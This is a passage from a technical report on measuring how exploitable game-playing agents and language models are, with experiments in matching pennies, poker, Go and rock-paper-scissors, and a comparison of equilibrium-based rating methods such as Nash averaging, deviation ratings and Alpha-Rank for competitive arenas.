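Foster set *k* to 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other's two choices equally good. Row therefore chooses Top half the time whatever *k* is, and Column chooses Left with probability 1/*k*.

The models instead favored the action that could earn them the largest prize. When *k* was 8 and they had no way to generate random numbers, all six chose Top as Row at least 95% of the time. If Row always chooses Top, Column can always choose Right and earn 2 instead of the equilibrium 1.5, a gain of 33%. Row's earnings then fall from 1.875 to 1.

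The models often calculated the right probabilities but did not use them. In all 28 replies that Foster sampled from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single choice.

When *k* was 2, the models playing Row nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first. Half of the prompts listed Top first, so Top made up about 50% of their choices, as in equilibrium. Yet an opponent who knew the order in the prompt could have predicted almost every choice.

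Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. To estimate what an opponent could gain, he used half of a model's replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best action, then scored that action against the other half. The table gives the average gain over the opponent's equilibrium earnings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
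|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) |

The tool helped only if a model used it and chose suitable probabilities. Haiku used it in 99% of its decisions, and the opponent's gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when *k* was 4 or 8. Nemotron used it in 94% of those decisions, but when *k* was 8 it still chose Left as Column about 31% of the time, compared with 12.5% at equilibrium.

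An arena could easily miss this weakness, because a model that always picks Top loses only to an opponent that has detected the habit. Against an equilibrium opponent it loses nothing on average, just as always playing rock loses nothing on average against a random player.

Foster calculated the gains from recorded replies, and no such opponent played in his experiment. The percentages measure the opponent's gain, which equals the model's loss only when *k* is 2, because the sum of the two prizes can vary for any other *k*.

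### Whether real opponents could do this

Most of these exploiters had more access to their targets than a tournament opponent would, and some took a lot of computing to find.

| Target | What the exploiter could use | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit poker programs | The complete strategy | 76 processor-days |
| No-limit poker programs | Action probabilities for every hand the program might hold | No training; up to eight hours per 1,000 hands |
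| KataGo | The network's output for any position; unlimited games | 14% of KataGo's training compute |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Messages, proposals and scores from repeated games | About 56 hours on one GPU |
| GPT-5 nano | The same, through OpenAI's public interface | About 56 hours on one GPU and $300 in fees |
| Models in matching pennies | Five or 20 replies to each prompt | No training |

The objection is strongest in poker. Johanson and colleagues thought that an opponent who did not know the complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win the full 135 milliblinds from the least exploitable program. A real opponent would have to learn the strategy from the hands it played, often without seeing the other player's cards. Lisý and Bowling's exploiter also needed probabilities that nobody at the table could observe, and the developers of Slumbot and Act1 wrote special software to supply them.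 The poker figures are therefore better evidence that a large weakness exists than that a particular rival would find it.

Finding the weakness in KataGo, a Go program, required access to its network's output, which anyone can get by running a copy of the open-source program. A person can exploit the weakness without that access. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack from the exploiter's game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other strong programs.

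The exploiter, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore develop an attack on an open system and use it against a closed one. The attack on KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days to develop, but reusing it doesn't require repeating that computation.

The language-model exploiters needed the least access to their targets. Piche and colleagues attacked GPT-5 nano through an interface that any customer could use, and their exploiter saw only what an ordinary opponent would see. In matching pennies, an opponent needed only five replies per prompt to gain between 16% and 26% from the three commercial models without the tool. But it had to know the exact prompt, including the order of the choices. Foster leaves open whether opponents that learn as they play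 would discover the same habits.

All of these targets stayed fixed while the researchers looked for a weakness. If a developer patches the agent, a known attack may stop working, and a rival that can't develop a new one then gains nothing from the old one. An agent can also limit its losses without changing its weights, as the Advantage Alignment agents do when they stop cooperating with an opponent who takes too much.

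## Ratings that weight opponents by an equilibrium

An equilibrium-weighted rating weights opponents by an equilibrium of the payoff matrix instead of by how often they appeared. It reuses the arena's existing results, so it takes less compute than training an exploiter for every agent in every game. It removes most of the distortion that clones and uneven schedules cause. But the equilibrium contains only agents from the pool, so a weakness that none of them exploits still doesn't affect the rating.

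### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Nash averaging, alongside multidimensional Elo. It treats the payoff matrix as a game in its own right. Two imaginary players each pick an agent from the pool, the agents play each other, and each player receives its agent's result. A player may also pick at random, with a chosen probability for each agent. The rating takes four steps:

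1. **Set the payoffs.** For each pair, let *M*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that *i* beats *j*, minus one half. It is positive if *i* usually wins, and *M*(*j*, *i*) = −*M*(*i*, *j*).
2. **Find an unbeaten mix.** Give each agent *j* a weight *q*(*j*), with the weights adding up to one, so that Σ *q*(*j*) *M*(*i*, *j*) ≤ 0 for every agent *i*. No agent in the pool then beats the mix on average. At least one such mix always exists, and it is a Nash equilibrium strategy for the imaginary players.
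3. **Choose among several.** If more than one mix qualifies, take the one with the highest entropy, −Σ *q*(*j*) log *q*(*j*), which is the most evenly spread.
4. **Score the agents.** Each agent's score is its average payoff against the mix, Σ *q*(*j*) *M*(*i*, *j*).

Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds as the payoffs. Win probability minus one half is easier to read and stays finite when one agent wins every game.

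The table applies the method to the four-agent pool, in which A beats B and C, they beat X, and X beats A.

| Agent | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs X | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.45 | 0.348 | 0 |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 | 0.196 | 0 |
| C | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 | 0.196 | 0 |
| X | +0.45 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.261 | 0 |

If *a* is A's weight, *b* is the combined weight of B and C, and *x* is X's weight, then A breaks even against the mix when 0.30*b* = 0.45*x*, and B and C break even when 0.30*a* = 0.40*x*. Since the weights add up to one, *a* = 8/23, *b* = 9/23 and *x* = 6/23. B and C have identical results, so any split of *b* between them would work, and the entropy rule divides it equally.

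All four agents score zero, so A no longer leads. Using log-odds as payoffs changes the weights slightly, to 0.337 for A, 0.226 each for B and C, and 0.212 for X, but the scores are still zero.

Every agent with a positive weight must score zero. Step 2 rules out scores above zero. If an agent in the mix scored below zero, the mix would lose to itself on average, but it must break even. Zero is therefore the best possible score, and agents outside the mix score zero or less.

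In the plain averages, four more copies of X moved A from first place to last. Under Nash averaging, the five copies share X's weight, at 0.052 each. Every agent still faces the same mix of strategies, so all the scores stay at zero. An agent that won 20% of its games against each of the original four would get no weight and score −0.30, so adding even a hundred such weak agents would not change the other scores.

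If one agent in a pool beats all the others, it gets all the weight. Every other agent's score is then its result against that agent.

Clone invariance, the property that adding a copy of an agent changes no scores, can fail when agents tie. Suppose D and E are even, D beats F in 60% of games, and E beats F in 90%. Every mix of D and E is unbeaten, so the entropy rule gives them half the weight each, and F scores −0.25. If a copy of E joins, each of the three unbeaten agents gets a third of the weight, and F's score drops to −0.30. Balduzzi and colleagues state clone invariance as a general theorem, but it fails here because the entropy rule counts the copy as another agent. Such ties can occur in real records, since two equally strong agents finish a 40-game match level about one time in eight.

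### Games with more players or shared interests

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. In these games, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected result, and standard software finds one quickly. In other games, different equilibria can lead to very different ratings. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing a side of the road. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who keeps left does well only in the first. Finding even one Nash equilibrium can also be impractical when the game is large.

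*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. The definition involves a hypothetical mediator who draws one strategy for each player from a probability distribution that everyone knows. Before the draw, each player can either agree to play whatever the mediator assigns or commit to one fixed strategy. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains on average by committing. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, so at least one such distribution always exists.

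If *σ*(*a*) is the probability of line-up *a*, and *G*(*a*) is a player's payoff from it, the player's gain from committing to strategy *s* is

gain(*s*) = Σ *σ*(*a*) × (*G*(*a* with *s* in place of the player's assigned strategy) − *G*(*a*))

In an arena, the strategies are the agents that could fill each seat. A deviation rating is this gain, calculated as follows:

1. Find the distribution *σ* that makes the largest gain, over all players and all unrated strategies, as small as possible.
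2. Some gains now prevent the maximum from falling further. Give those strategies their current gains as ratings, and hold these fixed.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies until all have ratings.

Each gain is a weighted sum of the probabilities *σ*(*a*), so each round is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Every round rates at least one strategy, so the procedure always ends.

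For D, E and F, the largest gain cannot go below zero, because D and E always at least break even. D and E are therefore rated zero. The procedure then minimizes F's gain while keeping D and E at zero. It gives all the weight to E, the opponent against which F does worst, so F is rated −0.40.

Adding a copy of E no longer changes F's rating, and Marris and colleagues prove this in general. A copy adds a condition identical to an existing one and new ways to divide probability between the copies, but it doesn't change which combinations of gains are possible. The method finds a unique set of gains without selecting a single equilibrium.

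To test whether the ratings help select good strategies, Marris and colleagues started with eight random strategies per player in two small games, one zero-sum and one not. They repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random strategies. After each round, they computed an equilibrium among the current strategies and measured how much players could gain from any deviation allowed by the full game, including strategies outside the pool. Selecting by deviation ratings reduced this gain in both games, while selecting by plain averages reduced it only in the zero-sum game. They measured the strategies as a group, so the test doesn't show that any single highly rated strategy was hard to exploit.

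An arena could make only limited use of this method in larger games, because the calculation needs a payoff for every line-up. With 39 models and six seats, there are 39⁶, or about 3.5 billion, ways to fill the seats, before allowing for any symmetry between seats.

### What developers gain from each rating

A rating method also affects which improvements benefit developers. Liu and colleagues studied this in a simulated preference arena. Each simulated model has a level for each of several independent skills, and each prompt gives the skills weights that add up to one. One model's advantage over another on a prompt is the weighted sum of the differences in their skill levels. Every round adds a new model, built from random improvements and selected to have the highest rating.

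When developers maximised Elo, the models became more specialised. Liu and colleagues found that the average model's ability became steadily less evenly spread across the skills over 32 trials. This happened because Elo rewards improvement against the average prompt. If half of the total prompt weight falls on one skill and a quarter on each of two others, a point of improvement in the first skill raises a model's average advantage twice as much as a point in either of the others. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models made the specialisation worse.

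When developers maximised an equilibrium rating instead, the models stayed well rounded. The equilibrium gave more weight to prompts that separated the strongest models, and the skill that most improved a model's rating changed over time.

Opponents in a game arena play a similar role to prompts. A developer who wants a higher Elo rating gains most from beating common opponents and little from fixing a weakness that only one rare opponent exploits. The simulation shows that this incentive exists, but not how much it affects real developers, who also have other goals.

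The equilibrium rating in this work comes from a game with three players. A "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a third player chooses a prompt. The king gains when its model gives the better answer. The rebel's payoff is the negative of the king's, unless it picks the same model as the king, in which case it gets the lowest possible payoff. The prompt player gains when the two answers differ clearly in quality. A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change, on average, if the king always chose that model instead of following the equilibrium.

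This game can have many equilibria, and choosing one by ordinary entropy would make the ratings depend on clones again. Liu and colleagues therefore define an entropy that accounts for how similar two choices are, measured by the average squared difference between their payoffs, and treats exact copies as a single choice.

They tested the ratings on 17 language models and 500 prompts, then added as many as 500 duplicates of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 duplicates, the model had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers and may have favoured its own, so the test is better evidence that the method resists duplicates than that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model.

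Near-copies have no such guarantee, though Liu and colleagues found that the rankings changed only gradually as they added near-duplicate prompts. Nash averaging can behave similarly. Suppose two copies of X join A, B and C, and one copy happens to record a win rate 2.5 percentage points higher against each of them. The equilibrium then puts all of X's weight on the lucky copy. The other copy scores −0.02, and every other agent still scores zero.

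### Alpha-Rank and voting

*α*-Rank (Alpha-Rank) works for games with any number of players. It models a population that uses one strategy at a time and occasionally switches to another that does better against it. A strategy's rating is the long-run share of time the population spends using it.

In a simple version of *α*-Rank applied to the four-agent pool, a randomly drawn challenger replaces the current agent if it wins more than half of their games. A is the current agent 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, so A ranks first. With five copies of X, a challenger that beats A is drawn more often, so A's share falls to 12% while B and C rise to 29% each. This version can represent a cycle, but adding copies of an agent still changes the ranking.

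Voting methods treat each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents. They need only the order of the agents in each game, so an arena can combine chess wins with poker chips without converting them to a common scale. Marris and colleagues note the drawback that these methods discard the size of each advantage.

The voting method maximal lotteries is closely related to Nash averaging. For every pair of candidates, it takes the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second, then finds an equilibrium of the resulting table. If each match counts as one vote for the winner and every pair plays equally often, this table is proportional to the win probabilities minus one half, so the method finds the same unbeaten mixes as Nash averaging with those payoffs.

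Liu and colleagues point out that voting methods can protect against copied candidates but not against copied voters. If the voters are games, an arena that adds three close variants of chess gives chess-like ability three more votes. Kaggle's combined leaderboard has the same problem because it gives every game equal weight. Plomecka and colleagues list as a limitation that it doesn't adjust for overlap between games.

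### Kaggle's Equilibrium Rating

Kaggle Game Arena used an "Equilibrium Rating" for Werewolf. The leaderboard Kelly presents, dated 22 January 2026, ranks models by this rating and lists each model's average cost per game. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places.

Kelly's announcement doesn't give the formula, and the name could fit several methods. Nash averaging, deviation ratings and the method of Liu and colleagues are all equilibrium ratings, but they can give different results. For Werewolf, the ratings can also depend on whether the calculation treats playing as a villager and as a werewolf as separate choices, since a model may be much better at one than the other.

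Google DeepMind's open-source library *polarix* computes equilibrium ratings based on the work of Liu and colleagues. Its documentation doesn't mention Kaggle or Werewolf, so it isn't evidence of how the arena calculated its rating.

Kaggle's combined leaderboard of November 2026 uses Bradley-Terry ratings and covers ten games, not including Werewolf. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that Bradley-Terry assumes each model has a single transitive strength, and suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

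### Noisy and missing results

Small changes in results can greatly change an equilibrium-weighted rating. An example from Balduzzi and colleagues, converted here to win rates, has three agents. The first beats the second in 82% of games, the second beats the third in 82%, and the first and third are almost even. The table shows what happens if the first and third play 40 games.

| First agent's record against the third | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Third agent's score |
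|---|---|---|---|
| 19 wins, 21 losses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 wins, 19 losses | 0 | −0.32 | −0.03 |

If the first agent wins 19 games against the third, it narrowly loses that matchup, which completes a cycle, and all three agents tie. If it wins 21, it beats both of the others and gets all the equilibrium weight. The second agent then drops from a tie for first to a clear last place because of two games it didn't play, whereas Bradley-Terry ratings would barely change.

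Balduzzi and colleagues prove that if every entry in the measured matrix is within *ε* of its true value, no agent in the pool can truly beat the mix by more than *ε* on average. But a leaderboard ranks agents by their individual scores, which can change sharply even when the measurement errors are small.

Missing results can matter even more. Suppose an arena never pairs A with X and instead uses the Elo prediction from their other results, that A wins 97% of the time. A then appears to beat everyone and gets all the weight. B and C score −0.30, and X scores −0.47. The equilibrium calculation can't correct this error because it treats the prediction as a result.

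An arena that uses these ratings therefore needs enough games between all pairs, including those that look one-sided. Kaggle's scheduler instead cuts games between mismatched models. It also never scheduled 293 of the 6,972 combinations of pair and game, because the arena retired some models before they could play newer ones. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, by Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, studies the related problem of ranking agents from incomplete results.

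### An unbeaten agent can still be exploitable

The 2010 poker results show that a good score does not guarantee low exploitability. Rockhopper beat each of the other six programs on average, so Nash averaging would give it all the weight and the best score, zero. Hyperborean.IRO would score −3 milliblinds per game, although it was less than half as exploitable as Rockhopper.

In a pool of KataGo and human professionals, the equilibrium would put all its weight on KataGo. The exploiter that beat KataGo in 97% of games would have no effect on the rating unless someone added it to the pool.

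An equilibrium-weighted score gives a lower bound on exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game where players swap seats, an agent's average loss to the equilibrium mix of opponents can't exceed its loss to the opponent that beats it by the most, and a best response to the agent wins at least as much as that opponent does. An agent that scores −0.30 therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.30 in the same units, apart from sampling error. For an agent that scores zero, the bound is zero, which adds no information because exploitability is never negative.

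Agents with tied ratings can also differ in their worst results. In the four-agent pool, all four score zero, but the worst result is −0.45 for A, −0.40 for X, and −0.30 for B and C. Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar tie between a human baseline and the best programs when they compared 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The equilibrium they used gave more weight to games on which the agents did badly.

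Marris and colleagues defend such ties. When they applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks, four models shared first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was best at something different, such as writing code or summarising text, so putting one first would require judging which tasks matter most. That is a good reason not to rank specialists by overall ability, but a user worried about exploitation still needs to know which of the tied agents has the worst weakness.

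Even a pool that contains the right exploiter may not separate the agents. As an example, the table gives the scores of the four rock-paper-scissors agents that never play paper, before and after an always-paper player joins. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Agent | Score without paper | Score with paper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% rock | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
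| 50% rock | −0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 25% rock | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always paper | – | 0 | 1 |

Once an always-paper player joins the pool, the equilibrium mix plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and every strategy breaks even against it. The always-rock player loses its false lead but ties with agents that are half as exploitable.

Adding more agents to the pool would not break the tie. When a pool covers all the important strategies of a zero-sum game, its equilibrium mix is also an equilibrium of the full game. The score then measures how an agent does against perfect play, and in rock-paper-scissors an agent that always plays rock breaks even against perfect play.

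Marris and colleagues prove that deviation ratings have a property called mixture invariance, which explains why the ratings do not reward unpredictability. An agent that chooses at random among several strategies gets the average of their ratings, weighted by how often it plays each one. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform random player therefore gets the average of the ratings for rock, paper and scissors. Exploitability does not average in this way, since each pure strategy has an exploitability of 1 and the random player has an exploitability of 0.

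They show the same result in a variant of rock-paper-scissors that penalises both players for making the same choice. They added the equilibrium strategy as a fourth option and noted that it was the only one of the four an opponent could not exploit. They wrote that it arguably deserved first place, but its deviation rating was the same as the other three's.

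## Which opponents an arena should include

If no opponent in the pool exploits a weakness, no method of weighting the results can reveal it. An arena meant to measure exploitability therefore needs opponents chosen for that purpose. Researchers have used rock-paper-scissors, played many times in a row against the same opponent, to test in detail how much a well-chosen pool can reveal.

### A pool of 43 programs

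*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses a pool of 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Competitors wrote 25 of them, and the other 18 were simpler "seed" programs. Some programs in the pool are weak on purpose. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and a program scores 1 point for winning a round and −1 for losing one. Each program has a record of the match's earlier rounds but not its opponent's identity.

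Each program gets two scores instead of one rating. The first is its average result against a random opponent from the pool, and the second is its within-pool exploitability. The table gives both scores for some of the programs, in points per match.

| Program | Average result | Within-pool exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 3.7 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Russrocker4 | 172 | 530 |
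| Boom | 169 | 28 |
| Pibot | 5 | 81 |
| Random play | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Greenberg, which won the second competition, has the highest average and loses almost nothing to its worst opponent. It extends an earlier winner that played whichever strategy had worked best so far, and it keeps many predictors of the opponent's next move, with several ways to respond to each. Phasenbott has the third-highest average, but it loses 112 points per match to one opponent. Russrocker4 and Boom would rank next to each other by average, but Russrocker4's worst loss is 19 times Boom's. Random play wins nothing, but its true exploitability is zero, and the measured 1.2 is sampling error.

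Lanctot and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a family of language models from 2022. The model predicted the opponent's next move from the rounds so far, and the agent played whatever beat that move. The version with 70 billion parameters averaged 201 points, with a within-pool exploitability of 46. The version with 7 billion averaged 199 but lost 165 points per match to its worst opponent. The averages alone would have shown hardly any improvement from the larger model.

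*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a newer but still small model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, in much the same way, and the model scored 193 and 67. These results are historical and don't show how a current frontier model would play.

### How much the pool missed

The Chinchilla agent never randomised. An opponent with a copy of the model could have predicted every move and won all 1,000 rounds, but the pool contained no such opponent.

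To estimate how much exploitability the pool missed in general, Lanctot and colleagues trained new adversaries against each of the 43 programs separately. They used two learning algorithms with four settings each and kept the best of the eight results. The trained adversaries won 420 points per match on average, while the best opponents already in the pool won 316. Within-pool exploitability was therefore 75% of the exploitability found by training adversaries.

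The five programs that are easiest to exploit raise that figure. Each loses at least 997 of the possible 1,000 points to an opponent in the pool, so the pool can miss at most 3 points for each. For the other 38 combined, the pool recovered at most 66%.

The trained adversaries also give only a lower bound on exploitability. Pibot plays a fixed sequence of moves derived from the digits of pi, so an opponent that knew the sequence would win every round. Its exploitability is 1,000, but no program in the pool wins more than 81 points from it.

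Even 66% is high compared with the results in poker. In the 2010 competition, Rockhopper's rivals exposed none of its weakness. In 2016, Slumbot's and Act1's losses to the other top programs were less than 1% of their losses to Local Best Response.

The rock-paper-scissors pool did better partly because the game is small. A player has three moves, and most mistakes are patterns in the order of moves, which a short program can detect. The pool is also unusually varied, since many people wrote its programs independently and some programs target particular habits. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on having programs that can exploit the various mistakes, and that another game would need its own collection. Designers of an arena for poker or negotiation can't assume that its worst recorded result is 75% of the true worst result.

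### Weak and predictable opponents

Weak opponents show whether an agent can take advantage of mistakes. Against perfect players, random play in rock-paper-scissors looks as good as the program Greenberg, because both break even on average. A weak opponent can also beat an exploitable agent, as always-paper beats always-rock.

The main drawback of including easily beaten opponents is that wins against them can dominate an average. Chinchilla's largest version won between 919 and 1,000 points per match from five very predictable programs. These programs make up 12% of the pool but accounted for 57% of the model's total winnings. Without them, its average would have been 99 instead of 201. Elo and TrueSkill only partly correct for this, as the inflated ratings in MindGames showed.

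Predictable opponents can also change who comes first. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments of a Colonel Blotto game in which a strategy divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. The first pool contained 205 strategies from human participants. The second added a few from language models, and the third had 207 from humans and 207 from models. Many of the models' strategies put 10 to 12 trips in a state, close to an equal split. One allocation, (4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13), won the first two tournaments but came fourth in the third, with 350 points to the winner's 357.

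That is a small change, and it has nothing to do with exploitability. An opponent can beat this allocation by giving up one of the states with 21 trips and sending each of the other eight one more trip than the allocation does. This takes 87 trips and wins eight of the nine states. The same method works against any allocation that uses all 100 trips, so every such entry is as exploitable as possible, whatever its rank.

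An arena should therefore include some weak opponents, but it should limit their share of the games or fix their ratings.

### Specialists

A specialist beats a few agents and loses to most others. One of the seed programs, Antiflatbot, is designed to exploit another, Flatbot3. Antiflatbot has the lowest average of all 43 programs, −648, but without it the pool could fail to expose a weakness that makes Flatbot3 lose up to 417 points per match.

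Keeping only the highest-rated agents is a common way to limit a pool's size, but it removes opponents like Antiflatbot first. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains partly against a league of fixed size. A new version of the agent enters the league only if its Elo rating exceeds that of the lowest-rated member, which it replaces. To broaden the range of opponents, the agent also trains against a long record of its past versions and hand-written weak players based on common human styles.

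Specialists need few games against agents they can't exploit, but an arena's organizers can't know in advance which agents those are. The organizers could run a short series between every specialist and every agent, then add games wherever the specialist does better than the ratings predict. Kaggle's scheduler instead gives mismatched pairs fewer games.

### Past versions

When developers improve an agent, it can stop beating opponents it used to beat. An arena can detect this by including old versions of agents as opponents. These versions already exist, so the arena only has to run the games.

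The clearest evidence comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of choosing an agent's training opponents, using one map and one match-up. They computed each agent's Elo rating against a separate set of test agents and recorded its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

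| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with more games against those that beat it | 1,273 | 70% |
| Its current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half its current self, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The last two agents are only 21 Elo points apart, which predicts that the higher-rated one wins 53% of their games. But the agent that trained only against its current self typically had a past version that beat it in more than half of their games, while the other agent won at least 71% of its games against each of its past versions.

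Past versions of an agent are limited as test opponents because they often share the current version's blind spots, as KataGo's did with the ring attack. They are also near-clones of one another, so adding many of them distorts averages and ratings.

An arena can keep a few representative agents instead of all of them. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analysed the results of 888 agents from AlphaStar's training and found groups that performed alike. Three groups consisted of weak agents from early in training, while specialised exploiters mostly fell into a group of their own. One or two agents from each early group might be enough, but exploiters need to be chosen more carefully, because two with similar overall results may beat different targets.

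### Exploiters trained against the leaders

AlphaStar's full training used a league that included exploiters. Three main agents, one for each StarCraft II race, trained against themselves and all past players in the league. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. Six "league exploiters" trained against all past players to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. The league periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as a new opponent, and the exploiters could then restart from a network that imitated human play.

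In the smaller test setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared the three leagues as wholes, using a score they treat as a measure of exploitability. The leagues scored 6%, 35% and 62%, where higher is better. Exploiters made the agents harder to beat because the agents could learn from their losses. Agents in an arena are usually fixed, so an exploiter there only measures a weakness and doesn't repair it.

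An exploiter's failure is hard to interpret. AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on, and Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of league training in the same game, suggests another explanation. It notes that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents, and reports that its own exploiters stayed competitive when they continued training. An exploiter that keeps starting again may fail because it has too little time to train, in which case its failure is weak evidence that the target is robust.

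AlphaStar earned a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players on the public StarCraft ladder, but it played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these conditions don't directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, is a more general method for growing a pool. It repeats four steps:

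1. Play the agents in the pool against one another and fill in the payoff matrix.
2. Compute a mix of agents from the matrix, for example its equilibrium.
3. Train a new agent to win as much as possible against that mix.
4. Add the new agent to the pool.

Suppose the pool starts with always-rock. The best response is always-paper, which joins the pool and takes all the equilibrium weight. The best response to always-paper is always-scissors, which also joins. The pool's equilibrium now plays each strategy a third of the time, no new agent can beat it, and the process stops. In a two-player zero-sum game, repeatedly adding an exact best response to the pool's equilibrium always leads to an equilibrium of the full game, but the process may have to add every strategy first, as it does here.

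This method's weakness for an arena is that it trains each new agent against the mix rather than against any particular agent. If the leader has only a third of the weight, the opponent that does best against the mix may not be the one that does best against the leader. Agents with no weight have no effect on the training. As a compromise, the 2017 paper gives every agent a minimum share of the mix. To measure how exploitable each leading agent is, an arena should train a separate exploiter against each one.

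Hennes and colleagues replaced the training in the third step with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that writes the new agent as a program. The model received the rules and either the code or a summary of the programs in the current equilibrium. After 20 rounds, they tested the resulting mixes against the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs. The version that searched most thoroughly for improvements averaged only 50 points, with a within-pool exploitability of 25. A simpler version averaged 160, with an exploitability of 38. The margins of error of the two exploitability figures overlap, but the averages are far apart. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak opponents lose their weight in the equilibrium, so the search concentrates on not losing to strong ones.

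Programs like these would suit an arena because they take almost no compute to run and a person can read their code to see how they work. But a language model has no short source code for the program's author to study, so the author would have to work from records of the model's games.

Training exploiters is expensive. Nine of the 12 agents in AlphaStar's league were exploiters, and each agent trained on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days. The league in *TStarBot-X* produced 583 agents, of which 452 were exploiters. With language models, each episode played also costs money. An average episode at Kaggle cost about $9.50, so an exploiter that needed 10,000 training episodes at that price would cost $95,000 for one target in one game. Cheaper targets and shorter games reduce this cost considerably, as the $300 attack on GPT-5 nano shows, but an arena would still have to choose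 which agents to target.

### Held-out opponents

An agent may do well in a pool because its developers tuned it to the opponents there. To measure this in rock-paper-scissors, Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network against all 43 programs, and it averaged about 220 points per match. They then trained it against 33 programs and tested it on the other ten, repeating this with 50 different sets of ten. It averaged 120 to 130 points against the unfamiliar programs. The network had learned something general, but familiarity accounted for more than 40% of its original score.

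The same problem affects the best learning agent in the study. It trained against all 43 programs and a copy of itself, and reached an average of 258 with a within-pool exploitability of 11. Those are excellent scores, close to Greenberg's. But the agent had trained against the same opponents it was tested on, so the scores don't measure how it would do against a new one.

AlphaStar's developers also trained validation agents to follow particular human strategies and kept them out of the league. The main agents' results against these validation agents improved during training. This is better evidence of robustness than the exploiters' declining success, because the main agents never trained against the validation agents.

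Melting Pot, a DeepMind test suite for groups of agents, evaluates trained agents by placing them in games with agents they did not encounter during training. Many of the games reward cooperation, so the suite mostly tests how well agents adapt to unfamiliar partners.

Held-out opponents test whether an agent's good result depends on knowing its opponents. By themselves, they don't show how exploitable the agent is, because an opponent it has never met may know just as little about the agent. They also become less useful over time, because developers learn something about how a secret opponent plays from each published game record and, in an arena with frequent submissions, from their own scores. The operator therefore has to keep producing new opponents.

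### The MindGames Reference Set

After the MindGames competition, the organisers released a frozen pool of agents, the MindGames Reference Set, so that developers could compare new agents with the 2025 entrants. It contains three agents for Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia. All come from the top of the division for small models. The organisers also required low error rates, so that opponents' forfeits would not decide most results.

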